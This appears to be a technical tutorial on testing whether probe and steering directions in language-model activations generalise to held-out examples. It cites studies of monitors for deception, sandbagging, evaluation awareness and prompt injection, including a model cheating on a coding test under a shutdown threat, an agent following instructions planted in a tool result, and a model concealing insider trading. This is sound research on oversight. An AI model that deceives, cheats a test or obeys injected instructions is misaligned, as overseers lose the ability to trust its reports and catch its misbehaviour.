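# Testing whether a learned direction in model activations generalises to held-out examples

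## What a learned direction is and what it means for it to generalise

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it is a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates. The value of $d$ is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 4,096 in many models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers sometimes average the activations of several tokens and treat the average as one activation.

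Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes by looking at its internals, has found many properties that a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation vector $h$ can track, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. The weights form a vector, which becomes a direction $v$ when scaled to length one, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives each example a single score. A good truth direction gives true statements higher scores than false ones. If it still works on held-out text, meaning text that wasn't used to find it, it could serve as a monitor that needs little compute, or as a way to change what the model does. How it is likely to fail on held-out text depends a good deal on the method used to fit it.

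### From contrastive pairs to difference vectors

A direction is usually learned from a set of contrastive pairs, each made of two inputs meant to differ only in the property of interest. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) give a simple pair for honesty, in which the question "Is the sky often blue?" is followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They record the activation at each answer token in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives a difference vector, $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$.

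Subtraction cancels whatever the two inputs share, such as the topic and the phrasing of the question. It leaves the property and any other differences between the inputs, which can be large. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes pairs made by appending either a positive or a negative token to the same claim. Before normalisation, most of the difference within a pair probably reflects which token was appended.

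A learned direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to fit it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, fitted directions for evaluation awareness (a model's apparent sense that somebody is testing it) by wrapping identical task text in 36 combinations of framings. The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions fitted with the same framings on separate halves of the tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while two from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A test that held out tasks but kept the same framings would therefore have missed the dependence on framing.

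### Three ways to fit a direction

Difference of means is the simplest method. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average activations of the two classes,

$$v = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}.$$

When the examples come in pairs, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ equals the average difference between the positive and negative activations in a pair. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding this vector to every negative activation minimises the mean squared distance between the negatives and their positive partners, compared with adding any other single vector.

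Logistic regression instead looks for the best classifier. It models the probability that an example is positive as

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labels in the fitting data are as probable as possible. The direction is $w / \lVert w \rVert$, and it stands perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. A classifier of this form is a linear probe.

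Singular value decomposition (SVD) works on the difference vectors. Stack $n$ of them as the rows of a matrix $D$ and factor it as $D = U \Sigma V^\top$. The first column of $V$ is the unit vector that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i \cdot v)^2,$$

the total squared length of the differences along it. Keeping the first $k$ columns gives a subspace of rank $k$, which is useful when one suspects that the property occupies several directions. The squares make the sign arbitrary, so $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for this kind of work, flips $v$ if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones. Some implementations use principal component analysis (PCA), which in its standard form subtracts the average difference before the factorisation. That throws away the shift that all pairs have in common. As Im and Li point out, if every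 pair differs by exactly the same vector, nothing remains and the first principal component is undefined.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose the property moves an activation one unit along the horizontal axis, right for positive examples and left for negative ones. An unrelated feature, such as formality, adds $f(1,1)$, where $f$ is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$. The positive examples are at $(-2,-3)$, $(0,-1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(4,3)$, and the negative ones at $(-4,-3)$, $(-2,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$. Well-matched pairs share the same $f$, so every difference is $(2,0)$. If each positive example is instead paired with the negative example that has the opposite $f$, the differences become $(-4,-6)$, $(0,-2)$, $(4,2)$ and $(8,6)$, though their average is still $(2,0)$.

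The last column below gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Direction | Angle from the property's axis | AUROC on the eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, no regularisation | (0.71, −0.71) | 45° | 1.00 |
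| SVD, matched pairs | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.72 |
| SVD, mismatched pairs | (0.74, 0.67) | 42° | 0.63 |

With mismatched pairs, SVD mostly finds formality, because formality accounts for most of the length of the differences. PCA with the average removed would return exactly the diagonal. Logistic regression separates the classes perfectly by finding a direction along which formality doesn't affect the score, but that direction is 45 degrees away from the property. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a scenario of this kind to argue for difference of means. Which direction is better depends on the use. The logistic direction is the best detector of the three, but no step along it turns a negative example into its positive counterpart, whereas adding $(2,0)$ does.

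On real activations, the gap between the methods varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between the logistic and difference-of-means directions for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. PCA can give a worse direction. Im and Li added directions for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to a Llama chat model's activations. The model then picked the corrigible answer 90 per cent of the time with difference of means, 82 per cent with a classifier and 68 per cent with the first principal component of the differences.

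### Why a perfect score on the fitting data proves little

Take 20 difference vectors with no signal in them at all. Each of their 4,096 coordinates is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Average them to get $\bar\delta$, and score pair $i$ along that average:

$$\delta_i \cdot \bar\delta = \frac{1}{20}\Big( \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i \cdot \delta_j \Big).$$

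The pair counts as correct if this is above zero. The first term in the bracket is the pair's product with itself, which is always positive and is about 4,096 here. The other 19 products have random signs. Each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so their sum has a standard deviation of $64\sqrt{19} \approx 279$. Including the small variation in the first term raises the standard deviation of the whole bracket to about 293. The bracket would have to fall about 14 standard deviations below its mean to turn negative, so all 20 pairs count as correct.

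A new noise pair wasn't used to compute $\bar\delta$, so its score isn't raised by a product with itself, and it falls on the correct side half the time. With $\bar\delta$ scaled to length one, the fitting pairs score about 14.3 and new pairs score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A plot of the fitting pairs alone would look like strong evidence of a real direction, even though the data are noise.

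The inflated score is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, so it falls slowly as pairs are added. With 1,000 noise pairs it is still about 2, and about 98 per cent of the fitting pairs are still correct. The inflation is smaller in real activations because their variation is concentrated in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. But even if the noise occupied only 100 equally strong directions, 20 pairs would give about 99 per cent in-sample accuracy.

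The other two methods, logistic regression and SVD, can also fit noise. Twenty pairs give 40 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear boundary can separate 40 points in general position under any labelling, so logistic regression will find one. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove the stronger result that $n$ points in at least $n-1$ dimensions can be projected onto a plane to match practically any two-dimensional arrangement. They demonstrate this on gene measurements from 62 tissue samples. For SVD, the rank-20 subspace contains all 20 noise vectors.

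A probe can score well on held-out examples by learning the task itself instead of reading a property from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call this gap of 26.0 points selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a gap of only 4.5 points. These figures come from sentences outside the training data, but the probes could still predict the random tags because the same words appeared in training.

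A difference-of-means direction has much less room to memorise than a trained network, so Noël adapted the check by scoring a direction built to carry no information about evaluation. That direction still recovered a substantial fraction of each published evaluation-awareness score, because surface features of the text were largely enough to distinguish the two classes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks on the grounds that a high control score may not be due to the probe, since the activations themselves may encode what the random task requires. A high score on the real task may be easy to get for a similar reason, since *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that wide enough random features also permit a linear readout.

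### Four claims behind "it generalises"

People who report that a direction generalises may have tested any of four claims. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one does not establish the others.

When researchers say a direction generalises, they most often mean that it ranks new examples correctly, so that positives tend to score above negatives. AUROC measures how reliably this happens. The result can depend heavily on the choice of new examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe fitted on statements true or false by definition ranked empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99, while one fitted on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) ranked the definitional statements with an AUROC of 0.60.

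A monitor in use also needs a cutoff above which it raises an alarm, and the cutoff can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose the positives score 3 and the negatives 1 on the fitting data, so the cutoff is set at 2. If every score rises by 2 on a new source with longer documents, the positives score 5 and the negatives 3. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the monitor flags every example. Conversely, accuracy can be 95 per cent with a random ranking if 95 per cent of the new examples are negative and no example reaches the cutoff. *Latent Undertow* (2026) therefore reports both AUROC and accuracy at a cutoff fixed in advance, retraining each probe 29 times and leaving out one dataset each time.

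The claim about subspaces concerns how much of a new difference vector $\delta$ lies inside the rank-$k$ subspace fitted on the old ones. The usual measure is subspace energy, the fraction of $\delta$'s squared length that falls inside the subspace. A direction can order every pair correctly even when the energy is low, because each difference may have a small but consistent component along the direction while nearly all of it lies elsewhere. The ranking can also be terrible when the energy is high, because squaring discards the sign. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA 2 13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate into true and false along opposite directions. The differences from one set would fall largely in the subspace fitted on the other, but the direction learned from that other set would rank them backwards.

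The last claim is that adding the direction to activations, or removing it, changes what the model does on new inputs. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of a nonexistent country. The difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more, the opposite of the intended effect. They suspect the direction had captured differences in prompt structure. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the directions of hallucination probes, at six strengths each, and corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 settings.

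Marks and Tegmark compared probes of similar accuracy. They fitted truth directions on statements about cities, then tried to use them to make LLaMA 2 13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. They also fitted a difference-of-means direction on text with no truth value, contrasting likely with unlikely final words. Probes fitted on that text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets, yet the direction scored 0.70 in the same intervention. This is probably because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so pushing activations towards "probable" had much the same effect as pushing them towards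 "true".

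## Choosing the held-out examples

Whether a direction passes a held-out test depends heavily on where the held-out examples come from. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an extreme case from medical imaging. A classifier had to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays from properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings, without seeing the pixels. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 (chance is 0.5) in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into five parts and tests on each part a classifier fitted on the other four. On the dataset's official test set it was 0.496. The file properties happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training images, and a random split puts the same coincidence on both sides. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) similarly argues that no random split of one dataset can expose a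 fake-news detector's reliance on text length, because both parts contain that shortcut.

### Five levels of separation

A probe for deception might be fitted on false answers about capital cities that a model gave because it was prompted to play a liar. The table lists five ways to make the test examples differ from these training examples, roughly from the mildest change to the most severe.

| What is new | Example | What a pass rules out |
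|---|---|---|
| Items | Capitals of other countries, same prompt | The direction only fits noise or content peculiar to single examples |
| Template | The same instruction, reworded and laid out differently | It only tracks the fixed wording of the prompt |
| Topic | Lies about chemistry | It only tracks the vocabulary of the fitting data |
| Dataset | Lies that another team collected | It only tracks the habits of one collection, such as length, formatting or labelling |
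| Elicitation | Lies the model invents to win a game | It only tracks the instruction that produced the lies |

A high score on new examples is weak evidence on its own. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for malicious instructions planted on a computer-using agent's screen. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on new examples. When trained on shuffled labels, it still fitted the training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the test set, so memorised noise can't explain the 0.998. However, a control with scrambled text also reached 0.998, and a probe trained on instructions planted in the agent's text input scored at chance on the on-screen ones. The original probe had probably learned to detect extra text on the screen.

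The levels aren't nested, so a probe can pass a severe one and still fail a milder one. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A logistic regression probe fitted on any one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two, giving six cross-domain AUROCs of 1.000. But every lie came from the same roleplay template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected only the template would have produced the same scores. The experiment therefore rules out dependence on the subject matter, but not on the wording of the prompt.

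Nyoma then changed the format, fitting on roleplay lies and testing on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These probes represent each activation by its cosine similarities to 48 fixed prompts, which makes models of different sizes comparable. The change of format may therefore not account for the whole drop from 1.000. But 0.873 is better evidence for a deception direction than the six perfect scores, because the template can't explain it. Prompt length may explain some of the transfer between families. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, although the padding may have disrupted Phi-3.

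### Splitting the data

Both members of a contrastive pair belong on the same side of every split. Suppose a pair consists of an honest and a dishonest answer about France. If the honest answer is in the fitting data and the dishonest one is in the test set, a difference-of-means direction picks up a small positive component specific to France. The dishonest test answer then scores too high, which lowers the AUROC, and pushes it below 0.5 if the direction carries no real signal. If two paraphrases of the honest answer are on opposite sides of the split, the one in the test set also scores too high, which raises the AUROC. When both members of the pair are in the fitting data, whatever they share about France cancels out.

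Pairs from the same source belong in the same split. A source is anything that gives a batch of examples common features, such as a published dataset, a prompt template, a seed document or the model that wrote the text. Two datasets that draw on the same collection of prompts count as one source. With six sources, the tester might fit the direction on four, validate it on the fifth and test it on the sixth.

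The validation source is for every choice that depends on scores, including the layer, token position, rank and any cutoff. Making these choices on the test set inflates the result. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUROC of a direction with no signal has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The best of 32 such directions, one per layer, would average about 0.62 if their scores were independent. In practice, the inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but trying several token positions and ranks increases it. When there are too few examples for a validation set, the significance test can include the choice. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unread or Unenforced?* by comparing the best score over all layers and positions with the best scores after shuffling the evaluation labels.

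The tester uses the test source only once, after settling all other choices. If the result leads the tester to change the method, that source has become validation data, and the next test needs a new source.

### Measuring item leakage

A test set that uses a held-out template or format can still contain the same items as the training set. Zhang and colleagues studied guard models, which screen prompts for harmful requests. They fitted a probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones in plain text, then scored it on transformed versions of the same prompts. Although the transformation was new to the probe, the probe could have classified the transformed prompts by matching them to individual prompts it was fitted on.

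To measure how much this helped, they fitted the probe on a random half of the prompts and scored it on transformed versions of both halves. The leakage is

$$\text{AUROC}(\text{new versions of fitted items}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{new versions of unseen items}).$$

Leakage is calculated from probes fitted on the same number of examples, so the difference isn't due to a smaller training set. Averaged over 200 random splits, it ranged from 0.147 to 0.238 on seven combinations of guard and transformation that changed only the surface of the text. On transformations that the guard's base model couldn't decode, it ranged from −0.011 to 0.048, as one would expect if a model has to decode an item to recognise it. The highest AUROC in the study fell from 0.985 when every prompt was in the fitting data to 0.845 on unseen prompts.

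A control that uses unreadable text shows how high a probe scores when there is nothing to detect, but it barely measures item memory, which requires readable text. A control score near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the real result is free of leakage.

Overlap between fitting and test data doesn't always matter. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits probes that detect violations of written rules. In its test set, 68 per cent of cases shared a source rule with the training data. The AUROC was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those with unseen rules. In one of the 19 domains, restricting the test to unseen rules lowered the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.731, but it also left only 18 violating and 13 compliant cases. An AUROC from so few cases has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could account for much of that fall.

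### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single test dataset may be unusually easy or hard, so leave-one-dataset-out testing uses each dataset as the test set in turn. With $K$ datasets, the tester fits the direction $K$ times, each time on $K-1$ datasets, and scores it on the one left out. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) recommends the method for recognising facial movements, partly because it avoids noise from random partitions. It also warns that datasets differ in how common the positive class is. One facial movement was present in 7 per cent of one dataset and 66 per cent of another, so accuracies on the two are hard to compare.

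*Latent Undertow* applies the method to probes for malicious prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. On held-out datasets it averaged 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164 between datasets. The paper gives the standard deviation between ordinary folds as 0.01 per cent in one place and 0.01 in another, but both are far below 0.164. An attention-based probe on the whole message averaged 0.918 on held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

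The AUROC understates the practical loss. With the cutoff set to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, the linear probe caught 97.4 per cent of malicious prompts in ordinary folds but 38.9 per cent on held-out datasets, even though the cutoff was reset for each dataset. With a cutoff fixed in advance, it classified 97.5 per cent of prompts correctly on one held-out benchmark but fewer than 3 per cent on APIGen-MT. That set contains only harmless conversations about using tools, and the probe flagged nearly all of them as malicious.

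The composition of the data explains why scores on ordinary folds were so high. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only malicious or only benign prompts. A rule that identified which dataset a prompt came from and guessed that dataset's majority class would be right about 93 per cent of the time without detecting malice at all. The rule works under a random split because every dataset has prompts in both the training and test sets. It can't be applied to a dataset left out of training, because that dataset's majority class hasn't been learned.

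The one-class datasets also limit the evaluation, because AUROC can't be computed without both classes. The average of 0.814 is over seven datasets, so its standard error is about 0.06 regardless of how many thousands of prompts they contain. A test like this should include positives and negatives from each source, and report the result for each held-out dataset alongside the average.

### Holding out a condition

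Neuroscientists use a similar test on recordings of brain activity. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call it cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Ordinary decoding trains a decoder on some trials from every experimental condition and tests it on other trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues instead test it on conditions absent from training.

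A probe fitted on both questions and statements can have perfect held-out accuracy even when a probe fitted on only one of them fails on the other. Suppose that the average activation is $(1,0)$ for true answers to questions, $(-1,0)$ for false answers, $(5,1)$ for true statements and $(5,-1)$ for false statements, with hardly any spread around these points. A probe fitted on all four groups can use the weights $(1,6)$. True examples then score about 1 or 11 and false ones about −1, so ordinary held-out accuracy is perfect. A probe fitted on the questions alone uses the direction $(1,0)$. Every statement scores about 5 along this direction, so the probe ranks true statements above false ones no better than chance. Fitting on the statements and testing on the questions fails too.

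This happens because truth moves activations horizontally in questions and vertically in statements, so the cosine between its two directions is 0. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) finds that, under mild assumptions, the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts largely predicts how well a probe transfers between them.

The measure works best on data that include every combination of the property and the other factors that vary. For $k$ two-valued factors, *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) fixes all the factors except the one of interest, fits a decoder there, and averages its performance over the other $2^{k-1}-1$ settings of the fixed factors. If the factors are truth, topic, template and length, then $k=4$ and there are seven settings to test on. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference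 in large language models* (2026) uses a version that needs no named factors. It divides eight conditions into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, fits a classifier on three conditions from each group, and tests it on the remaining two. The arbitrary groupings provide a baseline for the grouping of interest. A score reliably below chance means that the axis transfers with its sign reversed, which is how *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) interprets such results.

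*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an unreviewed write-up that LessWrong's automated screening rejected, shows how much holding out a condition can change a result. Its author told Gemma 2 2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown, and gave it a way to fake a pass. The 17 conditions combined three versions of this scenario with different emotion vectors added to the activations. The author then used logistic regression probes at seven layers to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model would cheat.

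In five-fold cross-validation the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 when the author held out one of three batches of samples, and between 0.49 and 0.52 when the held-out part was a whole condition. The author's explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the condition, and conditions differed greatly in how often the model cheated, from never to 56 per cent of the time. (The write-up calls the first result "within-cell", but this explanation works only if the folds mixed conditions.)

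A rough calculation from the published cheating rates, assuming equal numbers of samples per condition, gives an AUROC of about 0.75 for a score that depends only on the condition. Recognising the condition could therefore account for most of the apparent success, but perhaps not all of it. The test could also give a positive result, since probes for how the model framed its task, such as whether it rationalised the bypass, scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on held-out conditions. However, the labels for those probes are unreliable because the two language models that judged the responses hardly agreed on most of them.

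### Grading the size of the shift

A tester can also vary in steps how much the training data differ from the test data, to find where a probe stops working. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They kept the test datasets and the number of training examples constant and changed only where the training examples came from.

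The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as the answers the probe rates least reliable are discarded. It is 1 if the answers are discarded in the best possible order, 0 if the order is random, and negative if the order is worse than random. The table gives results for short answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a small neural network called SAPLMA, fitted on either a middle layer or the top layer.

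| Training data | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training split | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several datasets, excluding the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Most of the loss occurs early. Leaving out the test dataset already lowers the middle-layer probe's score by about a quarter. In all four shifted settings, the probe does worse than the probability the model gave its own answer, which needs no training and scores 0.57. On long answers, the same probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less. A single direction may do even worse, since Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes were sometimes much less robust than other probes.

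The scores don't fall steadily down the table. For the middle layer, training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on one dataset from the same task, which suggests that variety in the training data can matter as much as similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues also point out that the steps mix several changes, because a new task usually brings a new domain, a different answer length and a different level of difficulty. The design can therefore show that a probe fails at some distance, but not which change caused the failure.

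The two columns also matter for choosing a layer. They differ by 0.09 when the training and test data come from the same dataset, and by 0.49 when the training data come from several datasets for a different task. A validation set drawn from the training sources could easily miss a difference that determines whether the probe works at all on other sources. The validation source should therefore differ from the training sources about as much as the test source does.

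## Scoring separation on held-out examples

A tester can summarise the scores that a direction gives to held-out examples in several ways. Suppose the negative examples' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the positives' scores have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The tester sets the cutoff at 2.33, which 1 per cent of the negatives exceed. For examples from a second source, every score is higher by 1.

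| Score | Question it answers | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed projection of the pair differences | How far does the property move the score, and which way? | 2 | 2 |
| Share of pairs ordered correctly | Given both versions of one item, does the positive score higher? | 98% | 98% |
| AUROC | Does a random positive score above a random negative? | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recall at the old cutoff | How many positives would the monitor catch? | 37% | 75% |
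| False-positive rate at the old cutoff | How many negatives would it flag? | 1% | 9% |
| F1 at the old cutoff | How good is the balance of catches and false alarms? | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The share of pairs is calculated assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores in a pair, and F1 is calculated assuming that 1 per cent of examples are positive.

### Projections, pairs and AUROC

For a pair, the signed projection is $v \cdot \delta$, the positive member's score minus the negative member's. Activations vary in length between layers and models, so a raw gap of 2 is hard to interpret until it is divided by the standard deviation within a class. The sign has to come from the fitting data, and it is easy to get wrong because conventions differ. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a higher score means a text obeys the rule, whereas the guard models in the same comparison give higher scores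 to violations.

The share of pairs ordered correctly is the fraction whose difference, positive member minus negative, has a positive projection onto the direction. This share can be much higher than AUROC. Suppose the positive and negative members of three pairs score 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 1 and 0. All three pairs are ordered correctly, but AUROC compares every positive with every negative, and only six of those nine comparisons are correct, so it is 0.67. AUROC is lower because scores vary more between pairs than within them. That variation doesn't matter when testing whether the property shifts activations along the direction. But a monitor usually has to score one answer without its counterpart, so 0.67 is the relevant figure for monitoring.

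For two normal distributions with equal spread and means $d$ standard deviations apart, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 2 standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, including many that would flag half of all harmless text. A monitor that checks millions of responses needs a low false-positive rate, so it should be judged by the share of positives that score above nearly all the negatives. In the worked example, the cutoff of 2.33 is above the positives' average of 2, and recall is $1 - \Phi(2.33 - 2)$, or 37 per cent. Catching 95 per cent at the same false-positive rate would take a gap of about 4 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.9975.

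Recall at a low false-positive rate can be worse than normally distributed scores would give. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents. Two normal distributions with that AUROC would give a recall of about 71 per cent at 1 per cent false positives. The probe's recall was 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent false positives and 56.8 per cent at 2 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the false-positive rate is per neutral turn and the recall is per trajectory, but it suggests that a few neutral turns score far higher than a normal distribution would predict.

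AUROC is also not a reliable guide to which of two probes is the better monitor. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted sycophancy probes on several subjects and tested them on arithmetic. Two of the probes had similar AUROCs, 0.879 and 0.861, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent the first caught 20 per cent of the sycophantic replies and the second caught 5 per cent. Some of that difference could be noise, since 1 per cent of the 500 negatives is only five examples. They report no recall at this rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives.

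In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how many negatives a tester needs to certify a cutoff. If the tester draws $m$ independent negatives and sets the cutoff at the highest score among them, the chance that all of them fall below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^m$. This first drops below 5 per cent at $m = 59$, so the tester needs at least 59 negatives for 95 per cent confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent. For a rate of at most 1 per cent, the same calculation gives 299.

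The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one example. If each harmless agent task has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a probability of 5 per cent, about 40 per cent of those tasks will raise at least one.

### F-beta when positives are rare

Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one class, so neither depends on how common positives are. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really are positive, does. F-beta combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

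$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

The $F_\beta$ score weights precision and recall equally when $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight, which suits a monitor whose misses do more harm than its false alarms.

If 100 of 10,000 responses from the first source are positive, the monitor catches 37 of them and flags 99 of the 9,900 negatives, so precision is 27 per cent and F1 is 0.31. If half the responses were positive, the same monitor and cutoff would give a precision of 97 per cent and an F1 of 0.54. But a monitor that flagged every response in that balanced set would have an F1 of 0.67. Reports of F1 should therefore include the proportion of positives and, ideally, the F1 for flagging every response.

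A low F1 can also come from applying a bad cutoff to a good ranking. One guard model in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* ranked violations with an AUROC of 0.908 but had an F1 of 0.158 at its built-in cutoff. Resetting the cutoff with labelled examples from the target domain raised F1 to about 0.8. The effect was smaller in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which held out whole datasets of malicious prompts. F1 was 0.793 at the default cutoff of 0.5 and 0.848 at the best cutoff, 0.01. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because finding the best cutoff requires the test labels.

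### When the cutoff doesn't transfer

On the second source of the worked example, the ranking is unchanged, but false positives at the old cutoff rise from 1 to 9 per cent. Recall doubles to 75 per cent, so someone who reported only recall would think the monitor had improved. If the scores had moved down by 1 instead of up by 1, there would be almost no false positives, but recall would be 9 per cent.

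*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* measured this kind of failure across 20 regulatory domains, fitting a direction and a cutoff on one domain and testing both on another. The average AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A cutoff set for 5 per cent false positives in one domain gave a median of 7 per cent in other domains, but at least 26 to 31 per cent in the worst twentieth of cases. With a cutoff midway between the classes, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, so it did not reveal the problem.

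Gao found a more severe case with a Qwen2.5 7B agent that had just read a tool result containing a planted instruction. The probes had to predict whether the agent would follow the instruction in each of ten sampled attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over attempts, but at a cutoff set in advance to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. For two other probes, cutoffs meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 positive cases, but two more cases could have raised the first probe's recall to at most 5 per cent.

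Resetting the cutoff requires only negatives from the new source, which are usually easier to collect than positives. In the worked example, this restores the original 37 per cent recall at 1 per cent false positives. The examples used to reset the cutoff can't also be used to measure the false-positive rate. The result also no longer measures how the monitor would perform on a source that nobody had sampled beforehand.

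### A deception probe with its cutoff set on ordinary chat

The choice of negatives strongly affects the results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues looked for deception in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with probes fitted on two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the design, the system prompt in each pair tells the assistant that it is either honest or deceptive. The user then asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply is a true statement with its last five words cut off, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only this truncated statement, which is identical in both versions, so its wording can't reveal the label. The other dataset contains role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, such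 as a student who needs an extension for a late assignment.

The tests used more realistic behaviour, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. It detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when the cutoff was set for 1 per cent false positives on chat unrelated to deception.

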